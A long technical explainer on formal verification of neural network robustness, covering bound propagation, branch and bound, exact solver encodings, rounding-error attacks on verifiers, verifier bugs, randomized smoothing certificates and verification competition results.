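CROWN and DeepPoly, two widely used methods, do this for networks with many layers. They start from the output and replace each layer's values with linear bounds in terms of the previous layer, until only the inputs remain. The last step is to find the smallest value of the resulting lower bound, Ax + c, over the input box. For a box with centre x̂ and radius ε, this is Ax̂ − |A|ε + c (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025, *Clip-and-Verify*). Here A is (−1, 0) and c is 1.5, so the result is 0 − 1 + 1.5 = 0.5.

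The upper line for a ReLU depends on the lower and upper limits of its input, l and u. When l is negative and u is positive, the line is u(z − l)/(u − l). A verifier therefore has to bound the earlier layers first. When both limits have the same sign, the ReLU is 0 or z over the whole set and needs no approximation. All the looseness comes from unstable ReLUs, whose inputs may have either sign.

If a ReLU has a positive effect on the margin, the verifier needs a lower line instead. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is valid. An extension called α-CROWN adjusts these slopes by gradient ascent to raise the final bound. The bound stays sound throughout because a bad slope can only make it looser.

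Zonotopes also track how neurons depend on one another. A zonotope represents each neuron as a linear function of shared variables, plus an error term for every approximation made so far. In the worked network, this also gives y ≥ 0.5. Li and colleagues rank zonotopes as tighter than intervals but looser than the linear bounds of CROWN and DeepPoly when all methods start from the same limits for the hidden neurons.

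All these methods give up some precision. At (1, 0), the line z/2 + 1 allows each hidden neuron to be 1.5 although its true value is 1, which alone lets y fall to 0.5. No convex relaxation that treats each ReLU separately can do better on this example. A relaxation that treats both ReLUs together could include the constraint h1 + h2 ≤ 2, which gives a lower bound of exactly 1.5, but finding such joint constraints takes much more computation in a large network.

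### Branch and bound

When a bound is inconclusive, a verifier can divide the problem. Suppose we use only interval bounds and split the box at x2 = 0. In the half with x2 between 0 and 1, x1 + x2 lies in [−1, 2] and x1 − x2 in [−2, 1]. So h1 is at most 2, h2 is at most 1, and y is at least 0.5. The other half is the mirror image and has the same bound, so y is at least 0.5 on the whole box, which a single interval calculation could not prove.

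Boetius and colleagues describe the general procedure:

1. Put the whole perturbation set on a list.
2. Take a region from the list and compute bounds on the margin.
3. If the upper bound is negative, stop and report a violation, since every input in the region is a counterexample.
4. If the lower bound shows that the property holds, discard the region.
5. Otherwise, split the region and put the parts back on the list.
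6. If the list is empty, the property is proven.

The choice of split matters. Splitting the worked network at x1 = 0 leaves a half in which both sums can still reach 2, so interval arithmetic again gives a lower bound of −0.5 on y there. Tighter bounds also reduce the number of splits needed. After the split at x2 = 0, for example, linear bounds give y ≥ 0.83 in both halves.

With 784 inputs, halving each range once would produce 2^784 boxes, so verifiers for image networks usually split on unstable ReLUs instead. One branch assumes that the ReLU's input z is negative and sets the output to zero; the other assumes that z is positive and sets the output to z. The ReLU is linear in both branches and needs no approximation. Once the verifier has split on every unstable ReLU, the margin in each branch is exactly a linear function of the network's input, but the number of branches can still double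 with each split.

α,β-CROWN, which took first place in the 2026 competition, combines this kind of branching with CROWN bounds on a graphics processor. The α refers to the adjustable slopes. The β refers to β-CROWN, which adds the assumption made at each split, such as x1 + x2 ≥ 0, to the bound calculation. α,β-CROWN can also add cutting planes, extra linear constraints that exclude combinations of neuron values that the relaxation allows but the network cannot produce.

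Clip-and-Verify, a later addition, uses linear bounds to remove parts of the input box that cannot contain a counterexample. Suppose the constant in the worked network is 2.7 instead of 3.5. The true minimum of y is then 0.7, but the linear bound becomes y ≥ 0.7 − x1, which guarantees only y ≥ −0.3 over the whole box. Any counterexample must have x1 ≥ 0.7, so the verifier can discard the rest of the box. In the remaining strip, the inputs of both ReLUs lie in [−0.3, 2], and new linear bounds give y ≥ 0.44, which proves the property without a split.

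Zhou and colleagues report that clipping reduced the number of subproblems by up to 96% in some benchmarks. Their procedure for tightening bounds took 0.0028 seconds per round on a graphics processor. Gurobi, a commercial solver that they stopped after ten iterations each time, took 2.47 seconds per round with similar accuracy. This difference in speed largely explains why verifiers rely on specialised bound propagation even though general solvers can handle the same constraints.

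### Exact encodings

Another method is to use a solver to check whether any x in S has a margin of zero or less. The solver takes the network and these two conditions on x as a list of constraints. If no x satisfies them all, the network is robust on S. Competition files follow the same convention, so verifiers report "unsat" (unsatisfiable) for a proven property.

Mixed-integer programming handles problems in which some variables must be whole numbers and all constraints are linear. It represents a ReLU by adding a variable a that must be 0 or 1. For an input z between −2 and 2, the constraints are

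h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ 2a, h ≤ z + 2(1 − a)

If a is 1, the constraints force h to equal z, and if a is 0, they force h to be 0 and z to be at most 0. Two ReLUs have four on/off combinations. When both are on, y = 3.5 − 2x1, which is at least 1.5. When only h1 is on, y = 3.5 − x1 − x2, which is also at least 1.5, and by symmetry the same bound holds when only h2 is on. When both are off, y is 3.5. The solver therefore finds the true minimum of 1.5.

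A solver tries to avoid checking every combination by first letting a take any value between 0 and 1. The largest h the constraints then allow is z/2 + 1, the same upper line as in the linear relaxation. If the resulting bound is too loose, the solver fixes one of the binary variables to 0 and then to 1. This is branch and bound again, with a general solver computing the bounds.

Reluplex, a verifier from 2017, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. It first satisfies the linear constraints while allowing some pairs of z and h to violate h = ReLU(z), then repairs these pairs one by one. If a pair repeatedly needs repair, Reluplex splits the problem into two cases, one with the ReLU on and one with it off.

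Exact methods perform complete verification, which is NP-complete, so in the worst case the known algorithms take time that grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs.

### Lipschitz bounds

If a function has Lipschitz constant L, moving its input by a distance r changes its output by at most L × r. So if the margin has Lipschitz constant L and equals m at x₀, it stays positive within a distance of m/L. This gives a certified radius directly, instead of an answer for one chosen perturbation set.

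A simple way to get L is to find the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a distance and multiply these factors together. For the worked network and L2 distance, the first layer stretches every change by √2, the ReLUs never increase it, and the output layer stretches it by at most √2. So L is 2, and the certified radius around (0, 0) is 3.5/2 = 1.75. The corners of the box are 1.41 away, which proves the property for the whole box, with y at least 0.67.

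The same calculation fails in L∞ distance. Each of the two weighted layers can double a change, so L is 2 × 2 = 4 and the bound at radius 1 is 3.5 − 4 = −0.5, no better than the interval bound. The network's true Lipschitz constant in L∞ distance is 2, which would give the exact minimum of 1.5. The product is too large because the two layers cannot both double the same change.

In ordinary deep networks this error grows with each layer. Li and colleagues rank general Lipschitz bounds last for tightness, but note that the bounds can be tight for networks trained to have small constants. Once L is known, certifying another input takes only one ordinary run of the network. However, L has to be large enough to cover the steepest part of the network, even if that part is far from the input being certified.

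### Rounding errors

All the proofs so far use real numbers, but computers store a limited number of digits and round after every operation, so the result can depend on the order of operations. In single precision, which has about seven significant digits, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 when evaluated from left to right, because the 1 is lost in rounding. If the two large numbers cancel first, it gives 1. Software libraries add the terms of a network's weighted sums in different orders, so the same network can return slightly different scores on different machines.

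Jia and Rinard used these differences to refute proofs by MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming. They trained small convolutional networks on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10. They darkened a picture until MIPVerify could only just prove robustness, so that the proof would fail if they darkened it by another ten-millionth. Then they used the verifier to find the input in the perturbation set with the smallest margin, and added random changes of up to 2 × 10^−7 per pixel, keeping those that lowered the margin computed by the actual software.

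In 82 of 320 cases, the attack found an input inside the supposedly safe set that the network labeled differently. Each case paired one of 64 pictures with one of five implementations of convolution, the operation that slides a small grid of weights across a picture. With Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors, the attack succeeded for 32 of the 64 pictures.

Jia and Rinard chose these pictures to have almost no margin at their weakest point. The largest margin that the random changes overcame was 0.00032. Accidental noise will rarely hit such a point, so rounding should affect the flip probability P far less than errors in the noise model do. A worst-case proof, however, has to cover these points too. Jia and Rinard argue that proving a radius of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999 would not reliably fix the proof, because nothing guarantees that the rounding errors stay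 within that gap.

Looser verifiers can be safer here. MIPVerify certified all 32 original digit pictures and all the darkened ones. CROWN certified 29 of the originals but none of the darkened ones, because the slack in its bounds exceeded the tiny margins that the attack needed. This protection fails if an attacker can design the network. Jia and Rinard built a network with a neuron whose largest possible input was exactly zero, and CROWN proved that the neuron would never switch on. Rounding switched it on slightly, which was enough to exceed a competing score of 10^−7 and change the label.

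In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) also designed networks whose actual robustness differs from what a complete verifier computes. They exploited rounding errors in the verifier's mixed-integer solver, a weakness that sound bound propagation does not share.

A verifier that handles its own rounding perfectly can still give a misleading proof, because the deployed network may do different arithmetic from what the proof assumes. A designer could include a neuron that computes 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000, and make later layers swap two labels whenever the result is 0. In real arithmetic the result is always 1, so a proof about the real-valued network would never cover the swap. On a machine that adds from left to right, the swap would always happen. This is mainly a concern for people who receive a network from an untrusted supplier rather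 than training their own.

### Proofs that allow for rounding

The most practical remedy is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the computed bounds always contain the true ones. The bounds must also allow for rounding in the network being verified. PyRAT's developers claim that their zonotope-based verifier is sound for floating-point arithmetic on CPUs but not on GPUs, which it uses for larger analyses. Such a proof depends on how the deployed software does arithmetic. According to Jia and Rinard, switching to Winograd convolution or a lower-precision chip would invalidate the proof or require a new analysis, so they ask developers to state which implementations their proofs cover.

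Exact fractions would eliminate rounding in the verifier, but they are slow, and the proof would apply only to a network that also runs in exact arithmetic. Restricting the network itself works better. If all hidden values are multiples of s₀ and all weights are multiples of s₁, every exact sum of their products is a multiple of s₀s₁. As long as the rounding error is less than half of s₀s₁, rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple recovers the exact result. Every machine that meets this condition then computes the same scores. Binarized networks are the extreme case, with only two allowed values, and verifiers for them can be both sound and complete. Any such restriction requires the user to train and deploy a different kind of network.

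Rounding also makes it hard to judge counterexamples. Earlier editions of the verification competition accepted counterexamples that fell outside the specified limits, as long as they were within a small tolerance. As Ladner and colleagues point out, one tool could then prove a property while another refuted it, and both would count as correct. In 2026 the organisers required the input to lie exactly within its limits and ran the network in one fixed software environment. A counterexample whose output met the conditions only within a tolerance of 0.0001 still earned full points, but the organisers did not use it to penalise another tool's proof. They concede that these rules make the judging repeatable but do not settle which answer is right in borderline cases.

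### Errors in the verifiers

Verifiers are also complicated programs with ordinary bugs. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported proofs of every property in a set of tests on vision transformers, a type of image network. No other tool found a counterexample, but the proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) address this with tests whose answers are known in advance. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify chosen inputs near the edge of the perturbation set while classifying the rest of the set correctly. A training penalty kept each planted counterexample close to the decision boundary, so that the network's gradients would not easily lead an attack to it. They then attacked every case with 1,000 random restarts of 5,000 steps each and with AutoAttack, a standard collection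 of attacks, and kept only the counterexamples that neither found. This left 206 cases, and any verifier that declares one of them proven is wrong.

The test exposed false proofs by α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. On one network with average pooling, which replaces small patches with their mean, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT reported proofs of all nine false properties when they split on ReLUs. Both used the same library, whose code assumed that the patches never overlap. The developers fixed this programming error, which was unrelated to rounding, after receiving the test cases. The cause of Marabou's false proofs is unknown, but its developers suspect the connection to Gurobi.

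PyRAT produced no incorrect results in this test, but on the simplest convolutional networks it proved 25% of the cases without planted counterexamples, compared with 45% for α,β-CROWN.

A verifier can pass the test and still have bugs. The test networks have at most 75 inputs, and a bug in an operation they don't use would go unnoticed. Zhou and colleagues mixed in ordinary cases so that developers could not tell which properties were false. But *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) included a version in which every property is false and announced this in its description, so a tool could pass by never answering "proven" on that version.

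Proof-producing verifiers offer a more direct check. They write out each proof in a form that a separate program can check, so users don't have to trust the verifier itself. But Zhou and colleagues note that this approach is tied to particular verifiers and cannot test most others.

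## What does randomized smoothing guarantee?

Randomized smoothing provides a worst-case guarantee without analysing a network's weights. It replaces the network with a new classifier that takes a majority vote over the labels the network returns when random noise is added to the input. The method then certifies that no perturbation of the input within a certain L2 distance changes the outcome of the vote. This guarantee applies to the vote, not to the original network. It also relies on sampling, so it has a small chance of being wrong.

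### The smoothed classifier and its radius

Let f be any classifier, called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f is most likely to give to a noisy copy of x:

g(x) = the label c for which the probability of f(x + ε) = c is largest

where ε is Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation σ on every input value. A tiny change to x can switch the label f(x) abruptly, but it can't switch the vote abruptly if one label has a clear majority. The noisy copies of two neighbouring inputs have nearly the same distribution, so the share of each label changes only gradually between them.

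Lecuyer and colleagues were the first to derive a guarantee from this, using inequalities from the theory of data privacy. Their radius was smaller than it needed to be. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the exact one. Let p_A be the probability of the most likely label under the noise and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Then g returns the same label for every input within an L2 distance of

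R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.977) is 2, because a standard normal variable is below 2 with probability 0.977. If p_A is 0.6 and p_B is 0.1, the radius is 0.77σ. Instead of estimating p_B, most implementations use its largest possible value, 1 − p_A, which simplifies the formula to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). This lowers the radius in the example to 0.25σ. With the simplified formula, an input with p_A below one half gets no certificate.

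The theorem assumes nothing about f. It holds for a network of any size or design, and for classifiers that are not neural networks.

### Why the worst case is a half-space

Suppose there are only two labels and an attacker moves x by δ. All we know about f is that it returns label A for a share p_A of the noisy copies of x. The inputs with the other label form a region, and a noisy copy of x lands in it with probability 1 − p_A. Which region with this probability would become the most likely to be hit when x moves to x + δ?

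After the move, the ratio of the new density to the old rises steadily in the direction of δ and is constant at right angles to it. The most damaging region therefore contains every point beyond a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Cohen and colleagues prove this with an argument similar to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on choosing between two distributions.

In the worst case, a flat boundary separates label A from the other labels. This boundary lies at distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x, because noise added to x crosses it with probability 1 − p_A. As x moves towards the boundary, the probability of crossing rises, but label A keeps its majority until x reaches the boundary, where that probability is one half. Any other arrangement of the labels with the same p_A would let x move at least as far before A loses its majority, so the radius is safe for every f with that p_A.

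The theorem reverses Scher and Trügler's calculation for a flat boundary by computing the distance from the probability of a flip. This calculation fails for f when the boundary bends, but it gives a valid lower limit on the distance for g.

The certified radius R can be well below the distance x can move before the vote changes. In the earlier example of a hundred walls, each at distance 3σ, noise flips the label with probability 12.6%, so R is only 1.15σ, although x can move about 2.8σ. But no formula can guarantee a larger radius without more information about f, because for any δ longer than R, a flat-walled classifier with the same probabilities would change the vote.

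### From samples to a certificate

For a neural network, no one can compute p_A exactly. Cohen and colleagues estimate it as follows:

1. Run f on a small number of noisy copies of x, such as 100, and take the most frequent label as the candidate.
2. Run f on a much larger number of fresh copies, such as 100,000, and count how often the candidate appears.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on p_A from this count, with an error rate of, say, 0.1%.
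4. If the bound exceeds one half, return the candidate and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

The fresh copies in step 2 matter because a label chosen for its high count would tend to have a flattering count.

Suppose σ is 0.5 and all 100,000 copies get the candidate label. The earlier rule for draws without a flip gives a lower bound on p_A of 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, with 99.9% confidence. The radius is then 0.5 × 3.81, or about 1.9. If only 90% of the copies get that label, the bound is 0.897 and the radius falls to 0.63.

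No input can get a radius above 1.9 with these settings, however robust it is. Collecting more samples raises this limit very slowly, from 3.2σ with 10,000 samples to 3.8σ with 100,000 and 4.3σ with a million. Reaching 5σ would take about 24 million. The only other way to raise the limit is to increase σ, which makes the noisy copies harder to classify.

Using g afterwards also requires sampling, though far less. Cohen and colleagues' program predicts from as few as 100 noisy copies and abstains if the vote is too close. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, predicting from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds per picture. The program abstained on 12% of pictures with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker who stays within the certified radius cannot change g's label but may be able to make the vote so close that the program abstains.

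### The same samples bound the flip probability

If the winning label is also f(x), then p_A = 1 − P, where P is the probability that Gaussian noise flips the label of the unsmoothed network f. In the example, the 100,000 samples therefore show with 99.9% confidence that Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 flips the label of f with a probability of at most 0.00007, and that no perturbation shorter than 1.9 flips the label of the smoothed network g.

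The bound on P comes from the plain sampling described earlier and needs no theorem about smoothing. Smoothing adds a worst-case guarantee, but only for the smoothed classifier. The original network f may still have adversarial examples very close to x. In 150,528 dimensions, noise with σ = 0.5 almost always lands at a distance of about 194 from x, so f could mislabel every picture within a distance of 100, except x itself, without noticeably changing p_A or the certificate.

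For the same reason, a low flip probability at σ = 0.5, which is much stronger than camera noise, does not prove that P is low at σ = 0.01.

If the winning label differs from f(x) and p_A exceeds one half, most noisy copies have a different label from the original, so P also exceeds one half. The certificate for g can still have a large radius.

### The guarantee per pixel

If all 150,528 values in a digital picture change by the same amount, the L2 length of the change is √150,528, or about 388, times that amount. An L2 radius of 1.9 therefore guarantees robustness only to L∞ changes of up to 1.9/388, or about 0.005, which is slightly more than one of the picture's 255 brightness steps.

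The same figure limits what the certificate proves about accidental noise. Gaussian noise has an L2 length of about 388 times its standard deviation, so nearly all of it stays within the radius only if the standard deviation is below 0.005. In practice g would probably withstand much stronger random noise, because such noise rarely points in the worst direction, but the certificate does not prove this. Sampling has shown that f itself withstands noise with a standard deviation a hundred times that limit.

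The L2 radius would have to be 12.2 to guarantee that the label stays the same when every value changes by up to 8/255, a common target in research on attacks. With 100,000 samples, σ would have to be at least 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white, and f would have to give every noisy copy the same label. For CIFAR-10 pictures, which have 3,072 values, a σ of 0.46 would be enough.

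Cohen and colleagues argue that larger pictures can tolerate more noise. If a picture grows from 56 by 56 to 224 by 224 pixels, averaging each block of 4 by 4 pixels reduces the noise to a quarter. The larger picture should remain recognisable at four times the σ, which gives four times the L2 radius. But a change of a given size to every pixel also has four times the L2 length, so the guarantee per pixel stays the same. The argument works only if the additional pixels mostly repeat their neighbours, so it does not apply to a list of unrelated measurements.

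### Can a different kind of noise do better?

In 2020, three groups independently showed that changing the noise cannot remove the factor √d from the L∞ guarantee, where d is the number of input values.

*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) gives the easiest version of the argument to follow. It assumes that the noise is independent and has the same symmetric distribution for every value. For a classifier whose label depends only on the sum of all values, like the "day" classifier described earlier, the noise gives that sum a standard deviation of only σ√d. An attacker who raises every value by the same small amount a raises the sum by a × d. A change of a few times σ/√d per value is therefore enough to change the vote.

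The result holds for any noise of this kind, because the sum of many independent errors is nearly Gaussian whatever their individual distribution. Some choices are worse than Gaussian noise. For noise spread uniformly between −b and b, the largest L∞ radius that holds for all classifiers is below 2b/d, so it shrinks at least as fast as 1/d rather than 1/√d. With a standard deviation of 0.5 and 150,528 values, this bound is about 0.00001.

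*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick et al., 2020) drops the assumption of independence. It requires the guarantee to hold for every base classifier, at every input where the winning label leads by more than a fixed margin. For a fixed L∞ radius, the noise on at least 99% of the pixels must then have a variance that grows in proportion to d. The paper concludes that dividing the L2 radius of Gaussian smoothing by √d is close to the best possible method, and that the noise will overwhelm the content in large enough pictures. The averaging argument leaves some room for doubt about the second conclusion, because a picture with 16 times as many pixels needs 16 times the variance, which is exactly what it can tolerate if the additional pixels are redundant.

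*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) gives the most general result. It shows that a method that uses only the label probabilities under noise cannot certify useful accuracy beyond an L∞ radius of order 1/√d, even if the noise varies from one input to the next.

All three proofs treat f as a black box, so they do not rule out large L∞ certificates from methods that use more information about f, such as the bound propagation described earlier. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability*, a 2023 review, lists attempts to overcome the limit within smoothing, including double sampling (measuring label probabilities under a second noise distribution) and reducing the dimension of the input. It finds little work on the problem compared with the amount of theory. Smoothing over a few parameters, such as a rotation angle, avoids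 the problem because it does not perturb each pixel separately.

For L2 distance, the limit does not depend on d. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) discusses a bound by Wu and colleagues that multiplies 5/√d by the radius of a ball that holds most of the noise. For Gaussian noise that radius is about σ√d, so the factors of √d cancel and leave a limit of about 5σ.

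### Results on ImageNet

Smoothing produced the first certificates for ImageNet classifiers. Lecuyer and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 16% at an L2 radius of 0.5, and Cohen and colleagues raised this to 49%. They trained the base classifier, a ResNet-50, on noisy pictures, because an ordinary network mislabels too many of the noisy copies. More noise allows larger radii but lowers accuracy. The smoothed classifier was right on 67% of unperturbed pictures with σ = 0.25, but on only 44% with σ = 1.

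Better training methods raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 to 57% over the next two years. Salman and colleagues instead tried denoised smoothing, in which a second network removes the noise before an ordinary classifier labels the picture. The theorem still applies because the denoiser and the classifier together count as the base classifier f. With the denoisers of 2020, certified accuracy was only 33%.

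*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) obtained 71.1% by using a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate pictures by removing noise step by step, and they are trained to do this at many noise levels. The method rescales the noisy picture, chooses the step whose noise level matches σ, and has the model estimate the clean picture in a single pass. Running all the remaining steps gave worse results, probably because each step adds invented detail. Both the diffusion model and the classifier were pretrained, on more data than earlier methods used, which may account for part of the gain.

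The gain was largest at small radii. At a radius of 3.0, the method certified 13.1% of pictures, fewer than several older methods. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) attribute part of the loss to the denoiser's mistakes, which leave pictures unlike those the classifier was trained on. They searched for noise that makes the denoised picture especially hard to classify and trained the classifier on the results. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) used no separate denoiser and instead trained a single network to represent a picture similarly at different noise levels, then to label it.

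The table gives each method's certified accuracy on ImageNet, in percent, at four L2 radii.

| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | Pictures tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 49 | 37 | 19 | 12 | 500 |
| Carlini and colleagues | 71.1 | 54.3 | 29.5 | 13.1 | 1,000 |
| Lei and colleagues | 64.0 | 51.2 | 32.6 | not reported | 500 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74 | 64 | 40 | 29 | 100 |

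Each row combines classifiers with different σ, so no single classifier achieves all the figures in it. The last row is also uncertain, because it used only 100 pictures, which gives a standard error between 4 and 5 percentage points. Its three-point lead over Carlini and colleagues at radius 0.5 could easily be chance, though its lead at radius 3.0 is too large for that. Lei and colleagues report beating the diffusion method at every radius, but they reran it with a weaker classifier, which reached 61.0% at radius 0.5 instead of 71.1%. Their method beats the original figures only at the larger radii.

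All these radii are small for images of this size. A radius of 0.5, spread evenly over the 150,528 values, allows each value to change by a third of a brightness step, and a radius of 3.0 allows a change of two steps.

### The cost of sampling

Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds on a graphics processor to certify one ImageNet image with 100,000 samples. At that speed, certifying all 50,000 test images would take more than 1,500 hours. *RRISE* (2026) cites this figure as a reason to look for certificates that don't need many runs of the network for each new input.

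Denoisers add to the computing time. On a newer processor, Lei and colleagues measured almost 4 minutes per picture for the method of Carlini and colleagues with 10,000 samples, and 52 minutes for a variant that denoises in several steps and takes repeated votes. Their own smaller network took 6 seconds for the same number of samples and certified 62.6% of pictures at radius 0.5.

Taking fewer samples is a simpler way to save time. *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* (Seferis, Kollias and Cheng, 2024) found that using 10 to 100 times fewer samples typically reduces the radius by about 20% at the same confidence. The radius shrinks more for the most robust inputs. If all the samples agree, going from 100,000 samples to 1,000 lowers it from 3.8σ to 2.5σ, a 35% drop.

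*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) avoids most runs of the network by approximating it near x with a linear function, calculating how noise would spread through that function, and sampling from the resulting distribution over labels. The paper reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with nearly a tenth of the computation, and speed-ups of up to 494 times on small devices.

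This method's confidence bound applies to the approximate distribution, while the theorem requires a lower bound on the real network's p_A. Lin and colleagues offer a theoretical justification for their certificates, but a linear approximation is reliable only for small perturbations, and smoothing noise is large. Drawing more samples from the approximation cannot make the certificate valid without a separate bound on the approximation error.

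## How large a network, and how many inputs, can be verified?

The largest network in the annual verification competition has 138 million parameters and takes 150,528 input values. In 2025 the leading verifier settled all 18 properties posed for this network. The same verifier left 75 of 200 properties undecided for two image networks with only about 70,000 parameters each. Parameter count is therefore a poor guide to difficulty, which depends more on how many ReLUs can switch on or off within the perturbation set, how many inputs vary, and whether training kept the bounds tight.

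### Logic puzzles as neural networks

Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex in 2017 and showed in the same paper that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Their proof translates 3-SAT, a logic problem, into a verification problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "x1 or x2 or not x3", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. All known algorithms for 3-SAT need exponential time in the worst case.

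A competition benchmark called SAT ReLU uses a similar translation. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, a formula with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with v inputs, one hidden layer of c + 2v ReLUs and two outputs. The following construction has that size. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The clause above becomes

ReLU(x3 − x1 − x2)

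which is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The first output is 1 minus the sum of these ReLUs, so it reaches 1 only if every clause is true.

The inputs of a network can also take values between 0 and 1, and this would allow cheating. With every input at 0.5, all the clause ReLUs are 0, whatever the formula. The network therefore needs a penalty for each variable x:

ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1)

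This penalty is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between. The second output adds up the penalties. The formula has a solution exactly when some input between 0 and 1 gives a first output of at least 1 and a second output of at most 0. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve 3-SAT fast.

Networks with smooth activation functions are at least as hard to verify as ReLU networks, and the exact complexity of verifying them is still an open question (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*).

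NP-completeness describes the worst case over all networks and does not predict how long a particular proof takes. The SAT ReLU formulas have up to 100 variables, and so up to 2^100 combinations of true and false, but three verifiers solved all 100 instances in 2025.

### The convex barrier

Verifiers usually begin with a relaxation that takes far less than exponential time, replacing each ReLU with a convex region that contains its graph. If a ReLU's input lies between a negative limit l and a positive limit u, the smallest such region is the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Interval propagation, CROWN and DeepPoly all use regions at least as large as this triangle, so none of them can give a tighter bound than a solver that finds the exact optimum over the triangles.

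*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman et al., 2019) computed this optimum for networks trained on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, using more than 22 years of processor time. The optimum hardly narrowed the gap between the largest perturbations that verifiers could prove harmless and the smallest that attacks could exploit.

The worked network from earlier has the same gap. Its margin is y = 3.5 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2). When both inputs vary between −e and e, the true minimum of y is 3.5 − 2e, so the label is safe for every e below 1.75. Interval bounds give 3.5 − 4e, which proves the label safe only up to e = 0.875. The triangle relaxation gives 3.5 − 3e, which proves it safe up to about 1.17. Between 1.17 and 1.75, the label cannot change, but no method that relaxes each ReLU separately can prove it without splitting the problem.

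Branch and bound gets past the barrier by splitting the problem into subproblems, and cutting planes do so by constraining several neurons together. Semidefinite relaxations also constrain neurons together, through the products of pairs of neuron values. A network with 10,000 neurons has about 50 million pairs. In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put the practical limit of semidefinite relaxations at roughly 10,000 neurons, whereas linear bounds scale to millions.

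Chiu and colleagues combine the two approaches for L2 distance, where linear bounds are especially loose. The perturbation set is then a ball, but most verifiers enclose each layer's possible values in a box. In n dimensions, the corners of a box around a ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, or 28 times for 784 inputs. An earlier method, SDP-CROWN, used an ellipsoid as well as the box. Multiplying by a weight matrix usually tilts the ellipsoid, and SDP-CROWN then had to enclose it in a larger, untilted one. The new method keeps the tilted ellipsoid. On five networks for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, all small by the standards of the competition, Chiu and colleagues report verified accuracy 17% to 57.5% higher than the best existing methods achieve, or 27% to 63.5% higher with branch and bound.

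### What makes a network hard to verify

Two networks can compute the same function and still differ in difficulty. Suppose the input z of a ReLU always lies between 1 and 3, so that the ReLU is stable and simply returns z. Now replace it with

2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z)

This also equals z, but both new ReLUs are unstable. Relusplitter, another competition benchmark, makes networks harder to verify by destabilising neurons without changing the function the network computes. In 2025, α,β-CROWN decided 171 of the benchmark's 220 instances, and the next best tool decided 77.

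A larger perturbation set has a similar effect. As the radius grows, more ReLUs become unstable, meaning their inputs can have either sign, and the triangle relaxations of those already unstable get larger. Chiu and colleagues say this is why branch and bound, cutting planes and clipping help most at small radii.

The number of parameters matters much less when only a few inputs vary. One benchmark contains lattice networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs. A verifier can divide a two-dimensional region into small rectangles, and five tools, including SobolBox, which only samples, decided all 32 cases in 2025. A small network can still be hard for some tools when the property has to hold across a large region of possible states rather than close to one input. This is the case in a benchmark of controllers for a small drone, which includes a network with 275 parameters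 and six inputs. In 2026 two tools decided all 80 instances, but the third decided only nine, all of them violations.

### The 2025 competition

Seven verifiers competed in 2025. The people who proposed a benchmark set the time limit for each property, with a maximum total of six hours per benchmark. Each team chose one of three rented servers of equal cost. The winner, α,β-CROWN, ran on a server with 32 virtual processors and a graphics processor with 24 gigabytes of memory. Teams had to finalise their settings before the organisers published the final test cases. Any correct answer within the time limit earned full points, regardless of speed.

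The table gives the answers of α,β-CROWN on eight benchmarks, with the sizes from the competition's own overview.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Proven | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
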